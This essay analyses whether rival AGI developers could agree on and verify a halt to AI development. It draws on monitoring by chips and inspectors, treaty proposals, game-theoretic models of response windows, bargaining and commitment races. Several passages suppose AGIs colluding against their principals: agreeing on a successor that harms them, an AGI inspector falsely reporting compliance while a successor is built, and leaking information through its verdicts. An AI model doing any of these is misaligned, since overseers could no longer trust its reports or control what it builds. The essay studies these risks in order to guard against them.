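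Alignment may also take longer than *AI 2027* allows. Its Agent-4 learns to align a successor to itself in about a month, which Gatlen gives a 7% chance. Consensus-1 succeeds in both scenarios because the writers decided that it would, so neither is evidence that a joint successor would work. The scenarios also lend each other little support, because the writer of the second took Consensus-1 from the first after trying other endings that ran into problems.

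### An enforcer strong enough to stop everyone

To enforce a halt on every lab and state, a joint successor would have to find and shut down secret projects run by people with AGIs of their own. It would probably need to be at least as capable as those AGIs, and it would need control over a large share of the world's chips or weapons. A much more capable successor would be the kind of system the halt was supposed to prevent. Even one that was only about as capable would have far more power than any single AGI had before, so a mistake in its goals would matter far more.

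Building a successor to enforce the halt would also expose the AGIs to the same risk that made them want a halt, because the successor might not share their goals. Two AGIs designing it together could catch some of each other's mistakes, but not those they shared. They might also agree on a design that suited them both but harmed their principals, as happens in *AI 2027*.

A dangerous enforcer could still be better than a race. Suppose it causes a catastrophe worth −5 to each side with probability *e*, and otherwise secures a joint halt worth 2 to each. Its expected value to each side is then 2 − 7*e*. If both sides race with a one in four risk of catastrophe, the expected value to each is −1.25. On these numbers, the enforcer is better if *e* is below about 46%. But if the rivals could maintain the halt by safer means, they would have no reason to accept a risk close to that high.

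Someone would also have to decide when the enforcer should stop. An enforcer that its makers could switch off at will wouldn't bind them, but one that nobody could switch off would have to decide for itself when alignment was good enough for development to resume, and a badly worded treaty could last indefinitely. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls credible commitments "dual-use". A state that could bind its AGI to keep a promise could also bind it to carry out a threat.

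### Whether a narrow monitor is enough

Instead of an enforcer, rivals might need only a monitor that reports forbidden development and leaves the response to them. It wouldn't need broad goals or control over weapons, so it could be much less capable than an AGI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise leaves enforcement aside and concentrates on detecting secret violations by states that may spend billions of dollars on evasion.

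*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states would probably not need strong enforcement. It treats the race as a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. Verification would provide much of the trust that states need, and fear of a mutually dangerous arms race could provide the rest.

A monitor could work even if one side were still tempted to cheat. Suppose it detects cheating in time with probability *d*, and the other side responds by resuming the race. In the original prisoner's dilemma, cheating is then worth 3(1 − *d*), which is less than the 2 from a joint halt if *d* is more than one third. The cheater loses the benefits of the halt when the race resumes, so no enforcer has to punish it.

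But the more a lab values winning alone, the higher the chance of detection must be. If a lab thought winning alone was worth 20 instead of 3, the monitor would have to catch it more than 90% of the time. The calculation also assumes the other side could still catch up after the warning.

Some monitors could do a little enforcement without becoming powerful agents. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding mechanisms to AI chips that would let states check compliance without revealing their secrets, and enforce agreed rules automatically. Such a chip is far easier to inspect than Consensus-1, and a fault in it probably wouldn't threaten humanity. But it can't stop work on chips without the mechanism or detect hidden data centres.

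People could fill part of that gap. *Introducing Plan A* describes a plan in which American and Chinese auditors monitor data centres in each other's countries and track new chips from the factory, so that the United States can be confident that it is monitoring at least 98.5% of China's chips. China gets similar assurance about American chips.

A narrow monitor therefore looks like a better basis for a halt than a joint successor, at least until people know how to align such a successor. Using a monitor also reduces the advantage AGIs would have over humans in coordinating a halt, because people could use AGIs as tools to help design the monitor and search it for flaws, and negotiate the halt themselves. But a monitor constrains only the parties that accept it. If a government refused to install the chips or admit the auditors, the others would again have to choose between racing and using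 force.

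## Verifying that development has stopped

Before lab B can rely on a halt, it needs to know what lab A's AGI intends, whether A is still running the AGI that B inspected, and whether anyone is training a stronger system elsewhere. Tests, probes and the AGI's written reasoning can provide evidence about its intentions, but they can't reveal a training run in another building. If A's leaders gave that work to a separate team, the AGI might not know about it and could sincerely but wrongly assure B that A had stopped.

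Checking that A hasn't swapped its AGI is mostly a computer security problem. B can compute a short fingerprint from the weights it inspected, and the fingerprint will change if A alters any of them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests running both the inspection and the AGI's everyday work in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps their data private. If the weights in everyday use have the same fingerprint as the weights B inspected, B knows that these chips are running the same system. But existing chips may not withstand an attack by a determined state, and the check covers only the chips B knows about.

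### Counting chips and checking their work

A lab can hide an AGI's weights on a few disks, but it needs thousands of specialised chips to train a stronger one. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure computing power and that only a few companies have enough of it to matter. Most proposals for verifying a halt therefore start with the chips.

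Inspectors could begin by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Later, they could estimate each chip's location from how quickly it answers servers around the world. Each chip would sign its answers with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and many small sites could train a model together.

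Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. A data centre could log all its work, and inspectors could rerun a small sample to see whether the results match. If 1% of the entries in a log were false, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes putting devices on the network cables to record what goes in and out. The data centre would commit to its records before it knew which ones inspectors would choose, and inspectors would rerun the sample on computers with no outside connection.

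Another method is to slow the links between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast connections inside the group and very slow ones to everything else. The chips could still answer users' questions, which only requires sending text, but they couldn't efficiently work with other groups to train a large model, because training involves exchanging far more data. This method needs only minor changes to existing technology, while most of the others still need years of research.

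### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that relies on such methods. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence until people can do it safely. Under their treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, or single steps of arithmetic) and require approval and monitoring for runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The upper limit is low by 2025 standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

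Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their rated speed, they would take roughly four years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

Limits on chips wouldn't be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an unapproved run of 10²² FLOP could match what a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces now in a little over four years. A single invention can also bring years of such progress at once. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

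The treaty therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could monitor them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of banned research.

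Scher and colleagues think their treaty would work if countries adopted it soon, and they want it in force before AGI exists. Once an AI can do much of the work of AI research, they say, an agreement has to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which requires more intrusive inspections. A halt that AGIs arranged would face this harder problem from the start.

### Plan A

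Plan A, the main scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, allows more development and delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The United States and China agree to declare their chips, admit inspectors and make all AI research public. *AI 2040* presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

According to *Introducing Plan A*, most existing chips would be easy to find because they sit in data centres that are the size of small cities and use as much electricity as whole power plants produce. Inspectors could trace most of the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia.

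In the scenario, the world has AI chips equivalent to about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029, and about half of them are doing AI research. In the version where a country cheats, its secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, or one for every 200 doing research openly. If the speed of research grows with the square root of computing power, the secret project would move at about a fourteenth of the speed of open research, and would need about three and a half years to make three months of open progress.

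That calculation assumes that the secret project uses its chips no better than anyone else. The project could also benefit from published research or steal a more capable model. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project says its team had differing intuitions about covert projects and is still substantially uncertain.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

Inspectors have to catch cheating while the other side can still respond, but they don't have to make cheating impossible. Gan (2026) uses an economic model in *Agreements Have a Clock* to work out how long inspectors would have and how that time would change during a halt.

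In the main example, a leader and a follower six months behind both stop when AI can automate machine-learning engineering. If the follower secretly resumes, it advances through its own research and by picking up ideas the leader has already developed, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion is fast while the gap is wide but slows as it closes.

Suppose the gap is 29 units, the follower's own research covers one unit a month, and diffusion closes 13% of the remaining gap each month. The follower then needs 12 months to catch up. It gains about 4.8 units a month at first, a rate that would close the gap in about six months, but diffusion slows as the gap shrinks. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up along the way, likewise gives 12 months.

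The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own development. In the main example, restarting takes no time, so the window is 12 months at the start of the halt.

The window shrinks because both sides keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After a year in which both sides comply, the gap between them is unchanged, but a secret project would start with twice the research capacity. It would then catch up in 8.6 months, or in 5.7 months if it started a year later.

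A shorter window makes monitoring harder. Gan gives each side a payoff of 2.5 for a joint halt, 3.2 for a breakout that the other side doesn't answer, 1 for a race, and 0.6 for waiting while the other side advances. If monitors catch a breakout in time, the other side restarts and both sides race. If *c* is the probability of catching it in time, a breakout is worth 3.2 − 2.2*c* on average, which is no better than the halt once *c* reaches 32%. Evidence of cheating turns up at random in the model, so if the window is halved, monitors must find evidence at twice the rate to keep the same chance of catching a breakout in time.

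Each side's payoff is 1.5 higher with a halt than with a race, so neither will accept monitoring that reduces its payoff by more than that. Enough monitoring to verify the halt reduces each side's payoff by 0.86 at the start and by more as the window shrinks.

| Months into the halt | Response window in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the halt after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
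| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at 18.9 months into the halt, when the window is 6.9 months. After that, both sides would rather race, which is worth 1, than pay for enough monitoring to keep the halt. Gan also changes the assumptions one at a time.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both sides would keep the halt |
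|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the halt less dangerous, and so more valuable to both sides. When monitoring costs half as much, the limit is the length of the halt. Gan assumes a planned halt of 36 months, which would end before a breakout started after month 31.8 could succeed.

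Equal rivals have less time. A follower with the same computing power as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If each unit of monitoring cost half as much, the two could at least begin a halt. If the rivals are also equally capable, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately, so the halt depends on how long a lead the cheater needs to win. The halt lasts until month 12.4 if that lead is 12 months, but it can't start if the lead is six months.

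### How far to trust the dates

Gan describes the numbers behind these dates as a scenario, not estimates, and says that no evidence guides the values given to survival and strategic control. The model's main contribution is to show that time to respond can run out even if both sides keep every promise. Plan A would halt development at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040, so it would need much cheaper monitoring than in Gan's main example, or some way to stop the window from shrinking.

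Catching 32% of breakouts would be enough to remove the incentive to cheat, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring at the start of the halt, which would cost more than either side gains from halting. Deterrence this weak would offer little reassurance if a breakout could lead to a superintelligence that nobody can align.

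A breakout may also achieve less than the model implies. In the model, the leader loses its strategic position as soon as the follower overtakes it. But in the main example, the leader could wait out the full three years, restart, and still be first to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead before the leader builds that AI.

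A more dangerous race can make a halt harder to enforce. Gan's monitoring works because each side would rather return to the race than let a rival advance alone. When Gan uses the scenario's 80% chance that a race ends in catastrophe, the leader would rather keep waiting, so its threat to restart isn't credible. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough for the threat to be credible. Both sides would then keep the halt only until month 10.4, at the original cost of monitoring.

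In the model, the window shrinks as computing power grows, so a treaty could slow the shrinking by limiting the number of chips. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling existing chips and the factories that supply them. A country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it required for a breakout. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using current AI.

Under Plan A, countries keep building data centres, and the deal relies on the threat of losing them. In the scenario, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia, where the rival could seize them. If the deal collapses, each country is expected to destroy its chips before the other can take them. This gives a government a way to respond without rejoining a dangerous race, but it doesn't cover chips in a secret project.

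### What inspection gives away

Monitoring also creates a security risk, which Gan's model leaves out. As Gan notes, Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to assure compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector looking for a secret training run might see a lab's weights, research methods and the defences around its data centres, which a rival could use to copy the lab's work or sabotage it.

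An inspection that leaked the leader's ideas would also shorten the response window, because faster diffusion would let the follower catch up sooner. In Gan's main example, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, and halving the rate of diffusion would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

An AGI inspector could keep secrets in a way that a person can't. The labs could put it on a computer with no outside connection, let it read everything the inspected lab has, release only a verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant", and then erase the inspector. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a mutually trusted AI system for this kind of check, but warns that this approach depends on favourable developments in AI.

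One verdict a day for ten years comes to about 3,650 bits, or around 450 characters of text. This is far too little to smuggle out an AGI's weights, but it could be enough to describe a valuable research idea. To send a message this way, though, the inspector would have to falsely accuse A repeatedly, and A would notice.

Getting both labs to trust the inspector is the harder problem. If B built the inspector, A would worry about a false accusation that A could refute only by revealing its secrets. If A built it, B would worry that A had trained it to overlook something. They could build it together, but they would then face the same problem as in building a joint successor, on a smaller scale.

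Much of the verification work doesn't need an AGI. An ordinary program that both sides can read can compare a log with the results of a rerun. An AGI would be most useful for judgements that now require an expert, such as whether a project described as alignment research would also make models more capable. Rivals have to make that distinction to define a halt, and they can't make it by counting chips.

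An AGI inspector might also collude with the AGI it was inspecting. The two might expose cheating by A's leaders if both wanted the halt to last, but if both wanted development to resume, they could report that everything was in order while one of them built a successor. Running an independent program alongside the inspector would protect against some of this.

AGIs could also speed up the years of research that most verification methods still need. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that research done now could reduce the cost of verification and the security concerns about it. But human negotiators could use AGIs in these ways too.

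### When AGIs help the cheat

The same abilities would help a lab or state that wanted to break a halt. The MIRI treaty depends partly on watching a few skilled people, but copies of an AGI could do their work. Governments then couldn't learn much by interviewing the remaining staff, and fewer people could report a secret project.

Running an AGI to do research can also look like ordinary use. Slow links between groups of chips would prevent a large training run, but AGIs could still exchange ideas for better algorithms as text. Inspectors would have to check what the AGIs were working on, which again risks revealing secrets.

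A breakout would probably be faster too. In Gan's model, once AI surpasses human scientists in every field, research on the same chips runs ten times as fast as at the start of the main example. AGIs as capable as top human experts would be close to the upper end of that range, so a halt they arranged could leave much less time to respond than the 12 months in the example.

In the model, the cost of enough monitoring is proportional to its price per unit divided by the length of the window. If AGIs halved both, the cost would stay the same. AGIs would therefore make a halt easier to keep only if they cut the price of monitoring by a larger proportion than they shortened the window, and nobody knows whether they would. Even a very capable AGI would struggle to hide the electricity that large training runs use, but research that needs few chips would be easier to conceal.

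Commenters on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* discussed what would happen if someone discovered a way to build superintelligence with very little computing power. One proposed restricting the spread of AI research and having the United States and China station officials in each other's labs. Another replied that both governments would then learn of the discovery, and each could use it without the other knowing. The halt would then survive only if each government was frightened enough not to build superintelligence even if its rival might.

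That is a much higher bar than the assurance game requires. It is also where AGIs' judgement could matter most. A state that couldn't detect a rival's breakout might still trust the halt if it could confirm that the rival's AGI would refuse to help and that nobody could achieve a breakout without an AGI. The second condition would be hard to establish, because a government could keep a more obedient copy on a few undeclared chips.

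AGIs could also speed up the response to cheating by checking the evidence and preparing a restart within hours. In Gan's example, a two-month delay makes the halt end at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. But Gan assumes that every finding of cheating is correct. A monitoring system with a 1% chance of a false alarm each month would have a 45% chance of at least one during a five-year halt, and an automatic response could then restart the race by mistake. People would want time to check an alarm, but they would have less of it if a breakout could succeed quickly.

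### Developers outside the deal

Even a perfectly verified halt between two countries could fail if a third kept developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused, the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years. In the AI Futures Project's 2026 figures, which Gan uses, a generic follower is four to eight months behind the leader and would take about 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped.

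Gan's follower slows down once it reaches the leader's frontier, because it has nothing left to copy and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same level of capability. A weak outsider might therefore reach the frontier fairly soon but take much longer to build superintelligence, which would give the countries in the deal more time than the lag suggests.

Published models reduce this advantage. When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run it, train it further and remove its safeguards. If the countries in a halt let companies publish the weights of their AGIs, outsiders could start at the frontier. Plan A makes research public, but for this reason it recommends against releasing the weights of the most advanced models. The published algorithms would still help outsiders.

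Controlling chips is the main way to restrain countries outside the treaty. Under the MIRI treaty, members would stop selling those countries AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The treaty would offer security and access to AI for permitted uses to countries that joined, and it would allow sanctions against those that didn't. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could use stronger measures to disrupt the work. AGIs could help find the chips and trace how the country got them, but governments would still have to decide whether to act.

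## Agreeing on the terms of a halt

Even if rivals could verify a halt, they would still have to agree on its terms. A halt that froze every project where it stood would leave the current leader ahead when development resumed. The follower might therefore ask for more chips, access to the leader's models or a say in what anyone builds next. The leader might reply that it was already giving up a race it expected to win. Both could prefer many possible deals to racing and still race because they couldn't agree on one.

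Wars raise the same puzzle. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight when they could agree on a settlement beforehand and avoid the losses from fighting. He found three possible explanations: states may have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, they may be unable to commit to a deal, or the stakes may be hard to divide.

### How much there is to divide

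Fearon gives the example of two players who can keep $100 if they agree how to split it. They can instead fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. That leaves $40 to bargain over, which equals the combined cost of the fight.

To apply this to the race, suppose the prize for reaching superintelligence first is worth 1 and each side loses 0.05 by racing, whether or not it wins. The leader puts its chance of winning at 0.7, and the follower puts its chance at 0.5. They can't both be right, since the true chances can't add up to more than 1. Each side's minimum demand is its estimated chance of winning minus the 0.05 it loses by racing.

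| | Leader | Follower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own chance of winning, before sharing evidence | 0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| Minimum demand | 0.65 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Own chance of winning, after sharing evidence | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Minimum demand | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Before they share evidence, the two sides' demands add up to 1.10 of a prize of 1, so no deal satisfies both. Afterwards their demands add up to 0.90, which leaves 0.10 to divide, and the leader could end up with anything from 0.60 to 0.70.

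A plain freeze might fall outside that range. Suppose it is worth 0.75 to the leader, which keeps its lead and goes on selling its current models, and 0.25 to the follower. The follower refuses, because racing is worth 0.30 to it. To get a deal, the leader has to give the follower something worth at least 0.05, such as chips. The leader can give up to 0.15 before it would do better by racing.

Fear of a catastrophe makes a deal easier, even if the sides still disagree about who would win. Suppose both assign probability *k* to the race ending with nobody getting the prize. With the original estimates, their demands total 1.2(1 − *k*) − 0.1, which is less than 1 whenever *k* is above one in twelve. If *k* is one in four, the leader demands 0.475 and the follower 0.325, leaving 0.20 to divide.

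These calculations assume that neither side would rather gamble on winning the whole prize than take a guaranteed share worth the same on average. Fearon likens leaders who would rather gamble to compulsive gamblers, and doubts there have been many. But a lab that regarded second place as worthless could prefer the gamble.

### Why rivals don't just share the evidence

Fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same probabilities, so if they disagree, each must know something the other doesn't. Both would gain by pooling what they know, but each may get a better deal by exaggerating its strength.

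Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses in the region, and it knew how far reforms had improved its own untested army. Russia refused Japan's repeated offers of compromise because it believed it was stronger. Japan could have shown Russia its evidence, but that might have helped Russia prepare.

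A lab with a secret training method has a similar problem. Proving that the method works may show its rival how to copy it, but the rival has no reason to believe a bare claim, since a lab without a secret method could make the same one. Actions that require a sacrifice are more convincing. States mobilise troops to show that they are serious, and a lab could start a very large training run. But mobilisation can cause the war it was meant to avoid, and the training run would speed up the race.

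Rivals also have a reason to hide how much they fear the race. Suppose both agree that the follower has a 0.35 chance of winning, but the leader can't tell whether racing would cost the follower 0.05 or 0.20, and thinks the two equally likely. The follower would accept a share of 0.30 in the first case and 0.15 in the second. If the leader offers 0.30, it keeps 0.70 for certain. If it offers 0.15, it is equally likely to keep 0.85 or end up in a race worth 0.60 to it, which averages 0.725. The leader therefore makes the lower offer and accepts a 50% chance of a race that both sides would rather avoid.

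A leader that was more afraid of racing would offer more. If racing lowered its payoff by 0.15 instead of 0.05, the low offer would be worth only 0.675 to it on average, so the leader would offer 0.30. But a frightened follower that admitted its fear would be offered 0.15, so it has a reason to seem unworried. This is a problem for a halt, which depends on both sides recognising the danger.

### Whether bargaining or enforcement is harder

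AGIs might be better than humans at establishing who would win. Dai argues that AIs will coordinate more easily than humans. In an online discussion of that argument, one commenter said that bargaining over how to split the gains is a big obstacle to human cooperation, giving the examples of two children fighting over a toy, a couple arguing about the dishes, and war. The commenter asked why this bargaining would be easier for AIs.

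Dai thought enforcement was usually the bigger problem. Large companies suffer from shirking and political infighting because nobody can enforce a deal in which everyone stops. Academics focus on publishing papers because an agreement to reward publications is easier to enforce than one to reward important work.

The commenter then suggested that wars happen only when the two sides don't both know who would win, so AIs that were better at establishing this would fight less. Dai replied with the die roll described earlier, in which the two countries agree about the odds but still can't make a deal. Rolling the die would raise the stronger country's chance of conquest from 0.9 to 0.99, because nothing stops it from attacking after it loses the roll. The weaker country could instead surrender in return for compensation, but the stronger one could later take the compensation back.

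Fearon argues that when a declining state attacks a rising one, the underlying cause is a commitment problem, not the shift in power itself. A halt could fail in the same way, though more slowly. If its concessions let the follower catch up, the leader would have to trust the follower not to demand better terms later. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's account to AI and argues that commitment problems, more than private information, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

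Enforcement also matters when the stakes look indivisible. Only one lab can be first to superintelligence, but rivals could share the benefits, pay each other or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to allocate construction contracts. Fearon thinks domestic politics, more than the stakes themselves, usually rules out such solutions. Before the Franco-Prussian War, probably nobody suggested that the two candidates for the Spanish throne take turns, because it would have broken too many conventions. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem, because a lottery can divide almost anything if the loser is bound to accept the result.

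Dai's emphasis therefore seems right for states, which can't rely on a court to enforce their deals. But even if they could enforce a deal, they would still have to agree on its terms. Many deals could be stable, as with programs that can read each other, and the power to make binding commitments gives each side a new way to push for the deal it prefers.

### The race to commit first

In the game of Chicken, two drivers drive towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve or crash. Talks over a halt could have the same structure. In the table below, "insist" means holding out for your own terms, and A's payoff comes first.

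| | B insists | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **A yields** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If B sees that A can't yield, B gets 1 by yielding and −9 by insisting, so it yields and A gets 5. Each side therefore wants to bind itself first. If both bind themselves before either has seen the other's commitment, each gets −9.

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how this could happen between AGIs. Agents that choose only by expected consequences will give in to a credible threat, so each has a reason to make its own threat before it learns of the other's. They would all benefit from learning more before committing, but each gains by committing early, when it knows least. Kokotajlo wasn't certain this was a big problem, but said the stakes were high enough to give it much more thought.

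The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, gives a similar example in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of something they both want. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in their demands before finding out that they are incompatible.

This could undo the progress that the leader and follower made by sharing evidence. They had 0.10 to divide, on top of minimum demands of 0.60 and 0.30. Suppose the leader binds itself to accept no less than 0.69, and the follower no less than 0.39. Either demand alone would leave the other side better off than racing, but together they come to 1.08, more than the 1.00 available, so both sides race.

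AGIs that sincerely wanted to be fair might still fail to agree on terms. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

Suppose a deal between A and B would create 10 points of gains, but B can use no more than 6 of them. The Nash solution gives each side 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side 62.5% of its maximum, which is 6.25 for A and 3.75 for B. If A's AGI treats anything below 6.25 as bullying and B's treats anything below 5 the same way, their demands add up to 11.25 points, more than the deal would create. Each would punish the other for what it saw as an unfair demand.

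People are partly protected from this because they find it hard to bind themselves. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and points out how badly that could have gone if she had been able to commit to it credibly. An AGI might be able to commit itself this way by changing its code. Transparency would make the commitment more credible, and so more tempting. But it would also let rivals verify cooperative commitments, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains.

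Each AGI could promise to drop its demand if the other has already made an incompatible one. But the other side could exploit this promise by making a high demand, so each might prefer to keep its commitment unconditional. Another proposal is a compulsory waiting period, after which each side either makes its commitment binding or withdraws it. That would prevent some clashes, but the two sides could race again over the final decision.

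A sufficiently intelligent system might avoid the trap altogether, but the AGIs negotiating a halt would be much less capable than a superintelligence. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that a superintelligence could avoid it, but its author later found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and then claimed only that the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between commitments from becoming a disaster. The AGIs' labs might also have made a rash commitment for them, for instance by training them never to accept second place.

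### Revealing secrets on condition

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) proposes a way to share private information without being exploited. In the paper's example, one country offers another a division of some territory without knowing how strong the other's army is. The second country could let inspectors in to assess its army, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. The first country wouldn't risk a surprise attack on a guess, but it would attack if it knew the weak point. So the second country keeps the inspectors out. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it makes an offer too low for a strong opponent to accept, and if the second country is strong, they go to war.

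The second country can solve this by making disclosure depend on what the first has committed to do. Its program reveals everything if the first country's program is bound to accept the agreed terms and not to attack the weak point. Otherwise it reveals nothing and rejects the deal. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such programs can make any efficient (Pareto optimal) outcome stable, as long as each side expects at least as much from it as it could get if the others united against it.

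They also designed a program that does this by simulation. Like Oesterheld's, it occasionally cooperates without checking the other side, which makes it slightly exploitable. If it does so 1% of the time, a cheater could gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both AGIs in a secure box, where they can read each other's code but can send out only what both sides' commitments allow. If a copy tries to send anything else, the box deletes its contents. A follower with a secret training method could use the box to prove its strength before agreeing to a halt. The copies could study the method, agree that the two sides' chances were 0.65 and 0.35, and report only those numbers.

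DiGiovanni and Clifton describe this as an idealised standard that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions can meet. Each side must confirm that the code it reads controls the other's behaviour, which is difficult with neural networks. Labs that developed their AGIs separately might be unable to check each other's commitments at all. The method also allows many efficient deals without selecting one, so two sides that agree on the odds could still make incompatible demands for the remaining 0.10.

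### Making failed talks less costly

Rivals that can't agree on terms may still be able to agree on what happens if they fail to reach a deal. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, however they would have bargained without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for cases where people send representatives to negotiate for them. The people jointly change their representatives' instructions, without needing to predict what the representatives would otherwise have done.

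*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how this works in the game of Chicken above. It adds an option that B would never choose for itself, because it gives A 8 and B nothing. A and B then make a binding agreement to use this option where it helps, with payments between them. This gives each combination of choices a new result.

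| | B insists | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **A yields** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

For example, when A insists and B yields, B takes the new option and A transfers 3 to B, which leaves A with 5 and B with 3. When both insist, they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of full conflict and a 7 in 12 chance of the same result as if both had yielded. Each gets −2 on average.

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This preserves the relative advantages of insisting and yielding, so both sides should bargain as they would have before. A side that expected to win the original game can still expect to win, and neither has to admit that it would have backed down. But if both insist, each loses 2 instead of 9.

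The extra option is essential because, without it, the total payoff can never be more than 6, and three of the four outcomes already reach that total. Nobody can improve those outcomes for one side without making them worse for the other, so the payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 must stay the same. A formula that changes every payoff in proportion but keeps those three unchanged must also keep the −9 unchanged.

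Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest getting around this by selling a contract to an outsider, who would pay the two sides in advance and collect 24 if both insisted. The two sides would then avoid the conflict but pay the outsider as much as the conflict would have cost them. That might work for companies with modest sums at stake, but two rival states are unlikely to pay an outsider as much as a war would cost.

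*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes a different method, called renegotiation, which leaves the original demands in place and adds a fallback in case they clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda gives an example in which two AIs want to give a successor different values, and their demands would lead one of them to trigger a doomsday device. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still fight for control, but neither uses the device, which is much better for both.

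In the race, the fallback could itself be a halt. Under certain assumptions, renegotiation can leave each side no worse off than if it had accepted the other's demand in full. If the leader demands 0.69 and the follower 0.39, the leader would get at least 0.61 and the follower at least 0.31, each slightly more than that side would get by racing. The two sides might have to leave the remaining 0.08 unused, because rewarding stubbornness with it would encourage higher demands.

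That incentive is a general difficulty. If failure does less harm, each side can risk asking for more, so either may refuse to take part without some assurance that the other won't. The two sides could also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds of improvement on random games with three to nine options per player, using 50,000 games of each size. Allowing payments made improvements available more often but also tended to make choosing between them harder, since payments let each side argue for a larger share.

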